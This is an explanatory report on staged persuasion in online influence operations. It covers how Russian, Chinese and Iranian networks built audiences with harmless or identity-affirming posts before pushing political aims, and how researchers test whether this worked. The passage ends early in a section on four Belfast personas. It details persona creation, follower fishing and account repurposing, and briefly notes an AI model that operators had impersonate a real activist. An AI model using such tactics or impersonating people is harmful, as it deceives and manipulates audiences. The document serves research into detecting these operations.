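# Persuasion that builds trust with harmless content before steering beliefs

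## What is staged persuasion?

In staged persuasion, a persuader first makes contact with people without promoting their own aims, then later tries to steer the same people. Suppose someone opens a Facebook page for a mid-sized town and posts a photograph of it every day, such as the old bridge in fog, the market, or a school team with its trophy. After eight months the page has 10,000 followers. The owner then starts mixing posts about a foreign war in with the photographs, only a few at first and always taking the same side.

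If the owner hides who they are or what the page is for, they are running an influence operation, which is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does. This definition is close to the one in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which allows for any sender and for true or false messages. A government or a marketing firm can run such an operation, and every post in it can be accurate. A persona is the invented identity behind an account, such as a retired teacher who has "lived here all my life". The switch is the point at which the account begins to push its real aim.

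The photographs are innocuous content, meaning material that does not argue for the eventual aim. Some innocuous content is apolitical, like jokes and landscapes. Some is identity-affirming, which means it flatters local pride or voices a grievance the audience already has. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, summarizing research by Arif, Stewart and Starbird, describes operation accounts that blend into a community by affirming its experiences and beliefs. Identity-affirming content is hard to separate clearly from persuasion. A post complaining that the capital has always ignored this town takes no position on the war, but it may make a later post about the war's cost easier to accept.

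The clearest statement of the claim about a real account comes from Warren and Linvill's *Here's what Russia's 2020 disinformation operations look like*. They describe a viral tweet about a football player's charity work as "a Trojan horse to gain followers", and attribute the persona that posted it to the successors of Russia's Internet Research Agency. But they inferred the tweet's purpose, and the same persona posted uplifting and divisive material side by side.

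Staging does not by itself make persuasion manipulative. A charity that posts town photographs under its own name for a year and then asks for donations has staged its appeal without fooling anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In its account, rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and its goals are transparent. The town page fails the transparency condition even if every war post is true, because followers cannot allow for an interest they do not know about. The paper also separates process harm, which is damage to someone's deliberation whether or not the attempt works, from outcome harm, which is the bad belief or decision that may follow. Its tests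 of AI models track process harm through propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) and outcome harm through efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change).

### Finding people, keeping them, earning trust, steering

The owner of a broadcast account first has to reach strangers, and the platform may do much of this by showing them the account's posts. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) reports that posts from sources a user had no connection to made up 8% of Facebook Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 and 24% in the third quarter of 2023. A striking picture can therefore reach people who don't follow the account. Keeping their attention takes regular posting in a voice they recognize. In *Advanced Persistent Manipulators, Part Three*, Watts calls this mimicry and says manipulators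 "must invest months" in resharing popular members of the community, commenting on their posts, and passing on local news. In his scheme, mimicry follows the staging of accounts, reconnaissance of an audience, and targeting of segments within it. The later stages are placement of the desired message, amplification, and mobilization, when followers begin to act on what they have read. Watts bases the scheme on his own reading of the manipulators he has studied, so "months" is an expert's estimate, and he doesn't specify how many.

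Neither Watts's sequence nor the ten-phase model in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) has a separate step for trust. The ten-phase model, built to cover both influence operations and scams, includes only behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence. It excludes an operation's strategic goal because investigators can only hypothesize about it. This rule is sensible for investigators, but it leaves out the middle of staged persuasion, because trust exists in followers' minds. Nimmo and Hutchins also warn that not every operator goes through every phase.

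In a private conversation, the persuader picks a person, writes to them, and has to give them reasons to keep replying. Nimmo and Hutchins describe an Iranian hacking group whose members posed as job recruiters and built fake interview and chess apps, which delivered malware only after the target had interacted with the attacker in real time. The group wanted access to a device, but it followed the same sequence as staged persuasion. So do romance-baiting scams, where the courtship comes before the investment tip. Small group chats fall between private conversation and public posting. Goldstein and colleagues cite reporting that Iranian agents entered small Israeli WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels to spread polarizing content.

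Trust probably works differently on a public page than in a private chat. DiResta and Goldstein cite earlier research finding that a large follower count raises a page's perceived credibility, which gives operators a reason to fake one. In a private chat, the person judges by how their partner treats them, such as whether the partner remembers their sick dog, answers late at night, or confides in them in return. The partner can also wait to start steering their beliefs until this particular person seems ready, while a page owner has to switch for everyone at once. But members of a public audience can warn each other. Under posts on one page that DiResta and Goldstein studied, users pasted "Scam Alert" graphics for other readers to see. A private chat has no other readers who could give such a warning. So a finding about followers may not hold for people in private chats, or the reverse.

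### What has to be shown

To establish that staged persuasion happened and worked, an investigator needs evidence for three separate things.

The first is that people saw harmless content before the content meant to steer their beliefs. What they saw can differ from what the account posted. Someone who followed "Tyra" for the charity tweet and saw an attack on a politician a week later went through a staged sequence, even though the account had been mixing the two all along, but a newcomer who found the account through the attack did not.

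The second is that the same audience stayed when the message changed. Follower counts are weak evidence of this. DiResta and Goldstein trace a page called "Life Nature" that had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers. After its name changed in late December 2023, the page gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week. Almost none of these new followers had come for the band. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) describes a steadier case. An account with the persona of an attractive young woman tweeted romantic quotes until it had 40,000 followers. Its owner then sold it, and the buyer used it to attack a pro-opposition organization during Turkey's 2015 elections. In September 2022 it still had 34,000 followers. That suggests most followers stayed, though they may not have been reading its tweets.

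The third is that the earlier contact added to the later effect. Goldstein and colleagues point out that clicks and shares are poor proxies for influence, and that without a clear comparison group it is hard to say what exposure did to anyone. The comparison needed here has four groups:

**Added effect of prior contact = (steered with prior contact − unsteered with prior contact) − (steered without prior contact − unsteered without prior contact)**

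Suppose a researcher assigns residents of the invented town to the four groups at random, then asks each how strongly they support ending aid to one side of the war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages, also invented, come out like this:

| | Saw no war posts | Saw the war posts |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier contact with the page | 40 | 43 |
| Earlier contact with the page | 41 | 49 |

The war posts moved people with earlier contact by 8 points and people without it by 3, so earlier contact added 8 − 3 = 5 points to the posts' effect. Comparing only the two groups that saw the war posts would give 6, which is too high because the photographs alone had already moved opinion by a point. Looking only at the people with earlier contact would give 8, which includes the 3 points the posts can achieve without that contact. Random assignment matters because people who choose to follow a page about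 their town may differ from their neighbours in ways that also affect their views of the war.

The result can be zero, or negative if followers feel cheated when the photographs give way to politics. Even at zero, building the audience might be worthwhile, because a message that moves each reader by 3 points has a larger total effect when 10,000 people see it than when 50 do. The formula is meant to exclude this gain in reach, so both steered groups get the same posts. Discussions of "building trust" online often don't distinguish reach from persuasiveness.

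### Other reasons to post harmless material

An operator may post landscapes to disguise an account from the platform, without trying to win anyone's trust. Account warm-up is ordinary-looking activity that makes a new account appear real before its owner uses it, and it may be meant to get past a spam filter. The Chinese network Spamouflage mixed pro-China and anti-Western videos with innocuous landscapes and sayings. But Nimmo and Hutchins note that its accounts often made no attempt to attract an audience and that its posts typically got no engagement from outside the network, so the landscapes probably weren't earning anyone's trust. Warm-up can also be aimed at people, and then it overlaps with the early stage of staged persuasion.

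Another reason to post harmless content is to drown out politics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, analysed 43,757 posts from the leaked emails of a district propaganda office, and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. Roughly 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading (patriotism, inspirational slogans, tributes to martyrs) and almost none argued with anyone. On the day of riots in Xinjiang, the district reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the goal was distraction. If they are right, the cheerful posts are not preparation for later persuasion. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, describe a cruder version. Before the 2022 Beijing Olympics, accounts affiliated with China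 flooded the hashtag #GenocideGames with unrelated messages, so that people looking for discussion of the Uyghurs would have trouble finding it.

A page may also build an audience to make money. DiResta and Goldstein studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, of subjects such as cabins, children, wood carvings and Jesus. The median page had 81,000 followers. Many operators put a link to an ad-heavy website in the first comment, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. For some pages, DiResta and Goldstein could see only a push for audience growth with an "unknown ultimate goal". A page that turns to politics may still be seeking money, since politics also draws clicks. Stanford University's *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?* describes a network based in Kosovo that copied Fox News content for profit.

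Finally, the harmless posts may be left over from a previous owner. Elmas and colleagues define misleading repurposing as giving an account a new identity or purpose while misleading the public about its history, and they flagged about 106,000 Twitter accounts whose owners may have done this. Some owners grow such accounts themselves, while others buy or hijack them. In the Turkish case, the seller may have wanted only to sell the account. Followers still saw tweets about romance before tweets about politics, so the sequence could still have influenced them, but the early tweets are not evidence that anyone planned it.

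Several of these explanations would fit the timeline of the invented town page. The owner may have spent eight months gaining the town's trust, aging the account so that Facebook would not remove it, or living off advertising until posts about the war earned more than posts about bridges. Or they may have sold the page in month eight. Bonneau, Yin and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with real data in *What's the strategy of Russia's Internet trolls?* They found that Russian troll accounts shared a great deal of genuine local news, and offered three explanations: the operators were borrowing the trust Americans place in local media, building up "sleeper accounts" for later use, or choosing stories that would deepen polarization, in which case the harmless-looking posts were already steering readers.

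The surviving timeline may also be missing posts. Elmas and colleagues found that 519 of 1,595 repurposed accounts had lost at least one tweet around the time of the name change, compared with 75 of 1,385 other accounts that changed names. To learn why the early posts were there, an investigator needs evidence from outside the feed, such as internal instructions, records of who controlled the account and when, the destinations of its links, and any attempts to attract the people it later steered.

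## Did Russia's Internet Research Agency win audiences with harmless posts first?

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that ran influence operations for the Russian government between 2013 and 2018. Saletta, Stearne and Ebbott, in a University of Melbourne case study, put its staff at 400 to 600 at any one time and name the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin as its funder. It targeted Russian audiences first and began targeting Americans well before the 2016 presidential election. In October 2018 Twitter published more than 10 million tweets from 3,841 accounts it had linked to the agency. Facebook and Alphabet, which owns YouTube, gave records to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Facebook's records included about 61,500 posts from 81 Facebook pages and 116,000 posts from 133 Instagram accounts. Researchers can therefore compare what many of these accounts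 posted in their early months with what they posted later.

Some Internet Research Agency accounts began with harmless material and later turned political. But the accounts that drew the most response were mostly political or identity-affirming from early on, and some of the most harmless ones never became political.

### Followers who may not have come for the posts

Dawson and Innes (2019), in *How Russia's Internet Research Agency Built its Disinformation Campaign*, call the move from mundane to political posts "narrative switching". In the cases they describe, accounts often posted mundane content for a long time before the political posts, which were frequently pro-Russian. They also use the term for accounts that jumped from one political position to another, as the account they trace most closely did.

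One account, Thomas_Gerster, posed as a German. In July 2016 it belonged to a group of accounts that praised Chancellor Angela Merkel, often dozens of times a day, and insulted the anti-immigration party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). The group stopped posting on 12 August. While it was inactive, Thomas_Gerster's operator deleted 80% of the account's tweets. The account resumed on 14 June 2017 with news headlines, most of them retweets. On 24 September, the day of the German federal election, it began posting in favour of the AfD.

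The account had almost no audience to carry over, with eight followers before the break and only 75 when it returned. Anyone who first saw it after the break would have seen three months of headlines followed by campaigning, which looks like staged persuasion. Dawson and Innes offer several explanations for breaks like this one. The agency may have bought dormant accounts, an operator may have wanted to hide an account's political past, or managers may have moved staff to other work. They also suggest that the turn against Merkel was a response to her refusal, ten days earlier, to consider lifting sanctions on Russia, but they call this unsubstantiated.

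Larger accounts often gained followers by methods that had little to do with their posts. In follower fishing, an operator quickly follows hundreds or thousands of strangers, hoping they will follow back. A few days later the operator unfollows them, so the account appears to have many followers while following few people, which makes it look more authoritative to the platform's algorithms. Dawson and Innes found this pattern in 41 of the 69 accounts they checked, including all 17 that were already notorious and 24 of the other 52. Thirteen of the 69 also showed signs of bought followers. One German account gained 5,000 followers in one day in June 2016. Dawson and Innes couldn't tell whether the agency wanted this done or employees were cheating to meet their targets.

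A large following on one of these accounts is therefore weak evidence that its jokes or landscapes won anyone over. Some people who followed back to be polite may have come to like the persona later, but follower counts don't distinguish them from those who never looked at it again.

The accounts also kept posting harmless content alongside the politics. Dawson and Innes put the mix at very roughly 80:20, with the larger share about interests that suited the persona. A follower could have seen both kinds of post in the same week, so it's hard to date the switch to politics.

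### Political from early on

*Engaging with others* (Linvill and Warren, 2020), from Clemson University, gives the most detailed timeline of how the Twitter accounts behaved. It tracks how often the agency's personas replied to and retweeted people outside the agency. The paper studies three types of persona. Right Trolls were anti-immigrant and pro-Trump, Left Trolls often posed as Black activists, and Hashtag Gamers played word games in which users compete to complete a phrase.

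The personas introduced themselves by replying to prominent accounts in the community they wanted to join. Over a Left or Right Troll's first 1,000 tweets, replies to outsiders fell from about 15% of its output to less than 5%. During a growth phase that lasted until August 2016, the personas posted about half original material and half retweets of outsiders, and their average follower count climbed. In the final phase, amplification, more than 90% of their posts were retweets of other people. Right Trolls entered this phase in mid-September 2016 and Left Trolls in early October. By May 2017 the agency had boosted more than 100,000 outside accounts in this way, most of them small and in agreement with the persona.

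This looks like a routine that operators followed. When the agency added a new batch of Right Trolls in 2016, those accounts replied heavily that summer, long after the older accounts had finished their own replying phase. However, the phases describe who the personas were talking to, so the early posts didn't have to be harmless. A Right Troll could spend its whole growth phase complaining about immigrants. Median follower counts also rose less steeply than the averages, especially among Left Trolls, which suggests that much of the growth came from a few successful accounts.

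Linvill and Warren found no amplification phase for the Hashtag Gamers, the accounts most likely to turn political if harmless posts were bait. These accounts amused strangers in 2015 and 2016, posted less and less during 2017, and stopped in July. They also did little to steer the people who played their games toward the political personas, because when agency accounts retweeted each other, they overwhelmingly chose their own type. The main exception was the agency's fake local news accounts, which Right and Left Trolls retweeted in large numbers in mid-2015. The political personas therefore carried a good deal of ordinary news in their early months. The competing explanations that Bonneau and colleagues gave for the trolls' local news apply here too.

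Political accounts also drew far more replies. Freelon and Lokot (2020), in *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, collected 2,057,747 replies to agency accounts and grouped users by which accounts they answered. Four right-wing communities together held 47.5% of the users, a left-wing one 16.5%, and one concerned with Black American issues 14%. The communities around news, hashtag games, and health and diet held between 2.2% and 2.3% each. The health and diet accounts avoided politics altogether. Political posts invite more argument than diet tips, so replies probably understate how many people read the harmless accounts without answering them. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that the agency reached people through apolitical content.

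The Black community in this data is a less clear case. Its leading persona, @crystal1johnson, mixed denunciations of racism with celebrations of Black achievement, such as a tweet about an eighth-grader who had won the Texas spelling bee. Freelon and Lokot count the celebrations as apolitical, but they also affirmed Black identity and came from the same account as the posts about police violence.

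Jenna Abrams is a similar case. The persona passed as a young white American woman and had more than 70,000 followers when it was unmasked in November 2017. Xia, Lukito and colleagues (2019), in *Disinformation, performed*, analysed 2,894 of the account's tweets along with its blog and profile pages. They found that it used one set of techniques to make Abrams seem likeable and genuine, and another to fit in with American conservatives. Early tweets got almost no response, while later ones averaged as many as 700 likes and 500 retweets. One of the best-known tweets, from April 2016, claimed that the Civil War had been about money and had nothing to do with slavery. It drew attention by annoying people, including a journalist whose rebuttal was retweeted tens of thousands of times.

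Being likeable may have helped Abrams, but other things did too. Zhang, Lukito and colleagues found in *Assembling the Networks and Audiences of Disinformation* that partisan communities on Twitter contributed to the agency accounts' followings by retweeting them. Political content was part of how personas like Abrams first found an audience.

### Jesus, Texas and the election

Facebook and Instagram suited the slower approach better, because a page can build a stable community around a subject. The main analysis is *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, which the company New Knowledge produced for the Senate committee. They found that most posts on most pages simply reinforced camaraderie within a group. Political posts and posts attacking other groups appeared among them.

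Heart of Texas, for instance, posted outlines of the state and photographs of flowers as well as memes about secession and refugees, and users shared its posts 4.8 million times. The agency's most-liked Instagram post before the election was a picture of Jesus from an account called @army_of_jesus_. It got 87,750 likes in March 2016 and another 84,469 when the operator reposted it in June. The agency's Instagram post with the most engagement came after the election, in June 2017, when @blackstagram__ shared an image from a Black-owned leather goods company with its 303,000 followers, under a question about skin colour.

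How much of the output was harmless depends on what counts as harmless. Across all the platforms, DiResta and colleagues counted about 686,000 posts about the election and 6.5 million about other things, so roughly one post in ten concerned the election. Those posts drew 82 million of some 328 million engagements, or a quarter. (DiResta and colleagues give the figures as 11% and 33%, which are the ratios of election material to everything else.) Most of the posts were tweets, and on Facebook and Instagram election posts did about as well as others. These totals don't show how much was harmless, because the posts about other things include ones on police shootings, refugees and the war in Syria. The more than 3,000 posts about Syria on Facebook and Instagram alone, which began in February 2015, followed the Russian government's line.

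The timing differed by audience:

| Audience | Facebook pages | Followers | What the agency posted across platforms in election week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 25 | 1,446,588 | Claims of voter fraud and a stolen election, hints of rebellion |
| Black Americans | 30 | 1,187,810 | Black culture and police brutality, then calls not to vote |
| Left-leaning | 7 | 689,045 | Pride in group identity, calls to vote for someone other than Hillary Clinton |

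The pages aimed at the right-leaning audience backed Donald Trump from July 2015 onward, apart from a few early posts for Rand Paul, so they did not turn to politics late. The volume and subject of their posts changed as the election approached. Of 109 Facebook posts raising fears of voter fraud, 71 appeared in the final month.

The accounts aimed at Black Americans come closest to the staged pattern. They had built large audiences around Black culture, history and business, while posting regularly about police violence. Among the Black-focused Instagram posts of 5 November 2016, three days before the vote, DiResta and colleagues found only about five that were political. Over the next three days, several of these accounts told followers to boycott the election or vote for the Green candidate, Jill Stein. @blackstagram__, for example, told its followers to think twice before voting.

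But the earlier posts may not have been harmless. If the agency's aim was to keep Black voters at home, it was already working towards that when it spent a year posting that the country had no place for them. The calls to boycott drew on the same theme. These pages can be described both as identity-affirming content followed by a switch and as one long argument with its conclusion saved for the last week.

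Two Instagram accounts changed more clearly. The posts that Facebook attributed to @army_of_jesus_ begin in January 2015 with jokes about Kermit the Frog. In August 2015 a post announced that Homer Simpson was taking over the page, and the jokes switched to The Simpsons. The account turned to religion on 15 January 2016, after 915 posts. DiResta and colleagues think the operator probably found that the cartoon jokes weren't catching on but didn't want to lose the followers they had brought. They acknowledge that Facebook may have attributed the posts to the wrong account, though they found other accounts with similar histories. The second account, @_anonymous_news_, posted local news about Jackson, Mississippi, for almost exactly a year and stopped in May 2016. It returned on 9 November, the day after the election, as a Black gun-rights account. In July 2017, after another break, it became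 an outlet for conspiracy-minded activists, with a Guy Fawkes mask as its logo.

If the plan was to win the trust of people in Jackson and then steer their votes, the account came back a day too late. DiResta and colleagues suggest that the account changed because it was purchased or failed an annual review, since the changes fell on nearly the same date each year. The cartoon account looks like trial and error too. A marketer whose first idea fails will try another on the same followers, which can produce a shift from harmless to political posts that nobody planned.

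The agency could also use an audience's trust without changing its opinions. Some of its pages sought photographers for protests, volunteers to hand out flyers and people to teach self-defence classes, most often among Black followers. In spring 2017 Army of Jesus offered free counselling for sexual addiction, which DiResta and colleagues see as an opening for blackmail.

### Distraction as the purpose

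Cirone and Hobbs (2022), in *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, propose a different use for the harmless posts. In what they call flooding, entertaining or innocuous posts distract people by crowding out political ones. King and colleagues inferred this kind of distraction in China, and Cirone and Hobbs also cite research on Venezuela, where the government filled Twitter with unrelated posts during the 2014 protests. They asked whether Russia had used the technique on Americans.

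On this account, Left Trolls shared pop videos in place of posts that might have persuaded readers to vote, not to win their trust for later. An operator who wanted Trump to win would show less political content to liberals and more to conservatives as the election approached.

The two explanations predict different timing. If the agency used harmless posts to build an audience, those posts should be most common when an account was new and give way to politics as the election neared, when an audience was most useful. This should happen in both communities. If the agency used them for flooding, entertainment should increase late in the campaign, and only among the people it wanted to keep from voting. A mixture that stayed steady as the election neared would support neither explanation.

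To test this, Cirone and Hobbs first used a statistical method that places tweets on a few broad scales based on which common words appear together. One scale separated left from right, and another separated politics from entertainment. They then took 900 tweets from June 2016 up to the election, half from Left Trolls and half from Right Trolls, and had three people label each one as politics and elections, social justice and race relations, entertainment, or unclear. A label counted when two of the three agreed.

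Among Left Trolls, the share of tweets about politics or social justice was 19 percentage points lower in October and November than in the preceding four months (95% confidence interval 10 to 28 points), a relative fall of about 30%. The share also fell within individual accounts, so the decline was not due only to a change in which Left Trolls were active. Right Trolls posted much more but showed no significant fall in their share of political tweets. In the last week before the vote, about 35% of Right Troll tweets contained "vote", "election" or "support", compared with slightly over 10% of Left Troll tweets.

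This is the reverse of what audience-building predicts for the left-wing personas in autumn 2016, though it doesn't rule out audience-building earlier. Cirone and Hobbs conclude that the agency used apolitical content for recruitment, and they show that in 2015 the accounts without a clear ideology were contacting outsiders at extreme rates. The agency relied on those accounts and its fake local news until autumn 2016, when the partisan personas became much more active. Overall, the agency did move from harmless to political content, but it used different accounts for each, so a person who followed a hashtag game in 2015 wouldn't necessarily have seen a Right Troll in 2016.

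The change in the Left Trolls' content is fairly secure, even though the readers agreed only moderately on individual tweets (about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The purpose of the change is much less certain. The Left Trolls began retweeting outsiders almost exclusively on 6 October, just when their political content declined, and Cirone and Hobbs included retweets in their data. An account that mostly retweets other people will reflect their interests, and ordinary liberal users tweet about music, so the retweeting could have produced the same drop without any plan to distract people. Linvill and Warren interpret the October burst of tweets in nearly the opposite way. They think the agency may have been rousing left-wing users who already distrusted Clinton, ahead of the release of emails stolen from her campaign chairman, John Podesta. Comparing the Left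 Trolls' own tweets with their retweets would help decide between these explanations.

Flooding also needs volume. A government that controls its country's media can fill much of what people read, but a few hundred personas on American Twitter had to compete with every other account their followers followed. Cirone and Hobbs had no data on what appeared in those followers' feeds, so they can't say whether the entertainment displaced other content. They also accept that some of the behaviour may have been unintentional or uncoordinated.

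Their reading has some support from the other platforms, where DiResta and colleagues also saw an apparent effort to keep Black audiences focused on subjects other than the election. But on Facebook and Instagram, the agency later told those audiences not to vote. Cirone and Hobbs found such explicit messages rare on Twitter and suggest operators may have feared that Twitter would catch and delete them.

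### Whether followers stayed, and whether anyone planned it

To tell whether an audience stayed after an account changed its content, a researcher would need to track the same followers before and after. The Senate committee's data doesn't allow this. DiResta and colleagues received no follower counts over time, no comments from users and no record of how people had come to follow a page, so nobody can tell how many of the people who followed @army_of_jesus_ for Kermit posts were still there when it turned to religious ones. Linvill and Warren did reconstruct follower counts for Twitter, but their published averages end in October 2016, the month the Left Trolls changed their behaviour. An average can also rise while early followers leave.

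The nearest substitute is what people said to the personas after the change. Linvill, Warren and Moore (2021), in *Talking to Trolls*, gathered about 210,000 tweets that mentioned agency accounts between 8 October and 10 November 2016 and read a random 5,000 of them. Of the 4,489 they could classify, 76% supported the persona or its views and 13.5% attacked them. They trained a model on these labels to estimate how friendly the remaining tweets were, then compared the days when each account received friendlier tweets with the days when it received less friendly ones.

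For Right Trolls, followers grew 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points faster on days when at least 40% of mentions were supportive than on days below that level. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for only one of the three bands of support above 40%. For the other types of persona, support had no significant link with follower growth. Linvill and colleagues say the relationship isn't causal. A retweet from a conservative celebrity, for example, could bring new followers and friendly replies on the same day.

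So people were not turning against these accounts in the last month of the campaign. But 62% of the mentions were of one persona, @TEN_GOP, which claimed to speak for Tennessee Republicans. Its followers expected partisan politics and got it, so their friendliness doesn't show how people react when an account they followed for something else begins to campaign.

The best evidence that the agency planned this comes from former employees. Dawson and Innes collected at least seven journalists' accounts of interviews with them. They cite two reports, from 2014 and 2015, for a pattern in which accounts started out politically neutral and took a position later. Both reports appeared before the 2016 election, so hindsight about it can't have shaped them. They are evidence that the agency knew the method and used it at least some of the time. They don't show that the agency planned any particular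 account this way, and when researchers explain one account's history, such as the cartoon page's conversion, they are inferring the reason from the posts.

The same interviews suggest that operators posted much of the harmless material to meet quotas. On Twitter, they typically ran about ten accounts and had to tweet at least fifty times a day. On Facebook, they might run six pages and had to gain 500 subscribers by the end of the first month. Most had no ideological commitment to the work, and many didn't stay long. Retweeting a music video was a quick way to get closer to the daily quota, whether or not a manager had a plan for such posts.

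## Do recent operations follow the same sequence, and what has AI changed?

Social media accounts linked to Iran made the clearest switch in recent years. They posed as Scots, Irish people, Texans and Venezuelans, and began posting Iranian war propaganda within about a day of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. They had posted about politics from the start, so they switched from one cause to another more than from harmless material to politics.

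Operators now also use AI models to write posts, manage accounts and hold conversations. In the cases AI companies have published, the models mostly helped operators produce more content and disguise who was behind it. But one operator had a model impersonate a real activist in conversations with his contacts.

### Scotland first, then Gaza

Linvill and Warren (2024), in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, described an earlier version of the Iranian network, with more than 80 accounts on X that had made about 250,000 posts since late 2021. About 90% of the accounts posed as women, usually with stolen photographs of young, attractive people. The personas included a former nurse, a Liverpool supporter and a gamer with an interest in Islam. Together the accounts had nearly 250,000 followers and more than 3.2 million likes.

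The posts were less homely than the profiles and concentrated on British politics from a left-wing position, Scottish independence and, from October 2023, the war in Gaza. The accounts also posted a lot of engagement bait, such as pictures captioned "Retweet if you agree". Linvill and Warren only counted an account as part of the network if it had posted about Scottish independence. This helped exclude unrelated accounts, but it would also have excluded any account still in a wholly apolitical stage, so we can't tell from their sample how common that stage was.

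They attributed the network to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), or to someone working for it, mainly by tracing one invented story. On 16 November 2023 an obscure website claimed that American officers at the Souda Bay naval base in Crete had supposedly exposed US collaboration with Israel. The site shared an IP address with three fake news sites that Microsoft later traced to Iran. Three days later, the fake Britons began promoting the story under hashtags that nobody outside the network used, and 35 of them posted about it at least 238 times. The next day IUVM Press ran the same text. The US government had seized web domains belonging to that outlet in 2020, on the grounds that the IRGC was using them. The personas also began using an odd phrase, "Olympics with the taste of blood", just after a sister site of IUVM Press had used it. This evidence doesn't identify the individuals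 who ran the accounts, but it would be hard to explain if they were real Scots.

The accounts made a small switch of subject when they began posting about Gaza, which gives some evidence of how followers respond to such a change. Likes for the posts about British politics and Scottish independence rose and fell with the number of posts, but posts about Gaza got far fewer likes than their number would predict, and in some weeks almost none. The local posts were still doing well, so the followers probably hadn't left, but they seem to have skipped the posts about Gaza.

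This comparison is rough. Linvill and Warren sorted posts by keyword, which misses posts whose message was in a picture. A fake Scottish account posting about Gaza in late 2023 was also competing for attention with a huge number of real people posting about it. And readers can be influenced by a post without liking it.

### A change of subject within a day

Eighteen months later, Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, described at least 62 more accounts that they linked to the IRGC. The breakdown that The Jerusalem Post gives adds up to 61:

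| | Spanish-language personas | British Isles personas |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 13 on X | 34 on X, 9 on Instagram, 5 on Bluesky |
| Where they claimed to live | Texas, California, Venezuela, Chile | Scotland, England, Ireland, Northern Ireland |
| What they posted before the strikes | Attacks on Donald Trump and US immigration enforcement, support for Palestinians, protests at the US capture of Venezuela's president | Attacks on the Labour government, the Union and the royal family, support for Scottish independence or Irish reunification |
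| What they posted afterwards | Pro-Iranian war messaging | Pro-Iranian war messaging |

The accounts on X had made 59,403 original posts. After the strikes, some accounts praised Ali Khamenei, Iran's late supreme leader, as a martyr, and some shared an AI-generated image of a wrecked American base. The Instagram and Bluesky accounts followed in early March.

Attribution was easier this time because X had begun to show how an account connects to the platform. Five accounts had connected through X's Android app for Iran and ten through its app for West Asia, while claiming to be elsewhere. Instagram's data placed eight of the nine Instagram accounts in Iran. The operators also made mistakes. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles*, report that one "British" account copied another's post and left a Persian character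 at the start of a hashtag.

Press reports on the study differ on how long the preparation lasted. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien write in one place that the accounts had spent months cultivating followers and in another that they had spent years. Kornick (2026) reports in *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* that most were less than a year old and that the oldest dated from December 2023. If those ages are right, "months" is accurate for most of the accounts. Most also wouldn't have existed when Linvill and Warren exposed the earlier network, so they would have had to find their own followers.

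Murray told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the accounts "completely pivoted" once the war began, and that real Scottish and Irish people had been interacting with them before then. Some of the earlier posts were harmless, such as photographs of Scottish scenery, but most, as far as anyone has described them, were partisan. Followers who already disliked the British government saw posts that agreed with them, which this report counts as identity-affirming content. But if the operators wanted to divide Britain, those posts already served that purpose before the war, and arguing for Iran became a second purpose.

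The timing also makes it doubtful that the operators had planned this particular switch. Someone building an audience to steer it would presumably wait until the audience was ready. These accounts were created up to two years apart, yet they all changed the subject at the same time, when the bombing began. The earlier network had likewise started posting about Gaza as soon as there was a war there. Murray and Linvill, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, explain that Iran faced an existential threat and used everything it had, including accounts poorly placed to reach the American or Israeli public. A persona with a following among Scottish nationalists, for example, is poorly suited to helping end an American war.

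The IRGC may nevertheless have kept the accounts for emergencies like this one. In an interview with Tuquero (2026), Linvill says Iranian campaigns first join specific communities and later use the influence they gain to promote Iran's agenda and divide its rivals' populations. That would be a general policy of building influence without a fixed plan for using it. We can't tell from the feeds alone whether the IRGC was following such a policy or improvising.

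The public figures don't show what happened to engagement after the switch. Kornick reports that users reposted the X accounts' posts thousands of times and that the posts may have reached millions of people, but these totals cover the accounts' entire history, including posts about both Scotland and the war. Meta, which owns Instagram, told Kornick that a third of the accounts on its list were inactive during the war and that the rest had fewer than 2,000 followers between them. There was also little time to see whether audiences would stay, because the study came out on 11 March, eleven days after the strikes. Bluesky then removed all the accounts named on its platform, and X suspended most of the others.

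Other accounts reached far more people more quickly. *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, describes two coordinated pro-Iranian networks on X. They paid for verification badges, benefited from the platform's recommendation feed, and got more than a billion views in the first month of the war. An operator who mainly wants reach seems to have little reason to spend a year posing as a Scot. Doing so would make more sense if followers trusted the fictional Scot more than a stranger in their feed, but nobody measured that here.

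### Four personas from Belfast

*Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the most detailed history of individual accounts in this network. It follows four personas on X, Eoin O'Reilly, Conor Byrne, Fiona Doyle and Niamh McDonagh, who claimed to be students or graduates in Belfast. The operators created all four accounts on 16 August 2024, and by 4 February 2026 the accounts had posted 5,405 times.

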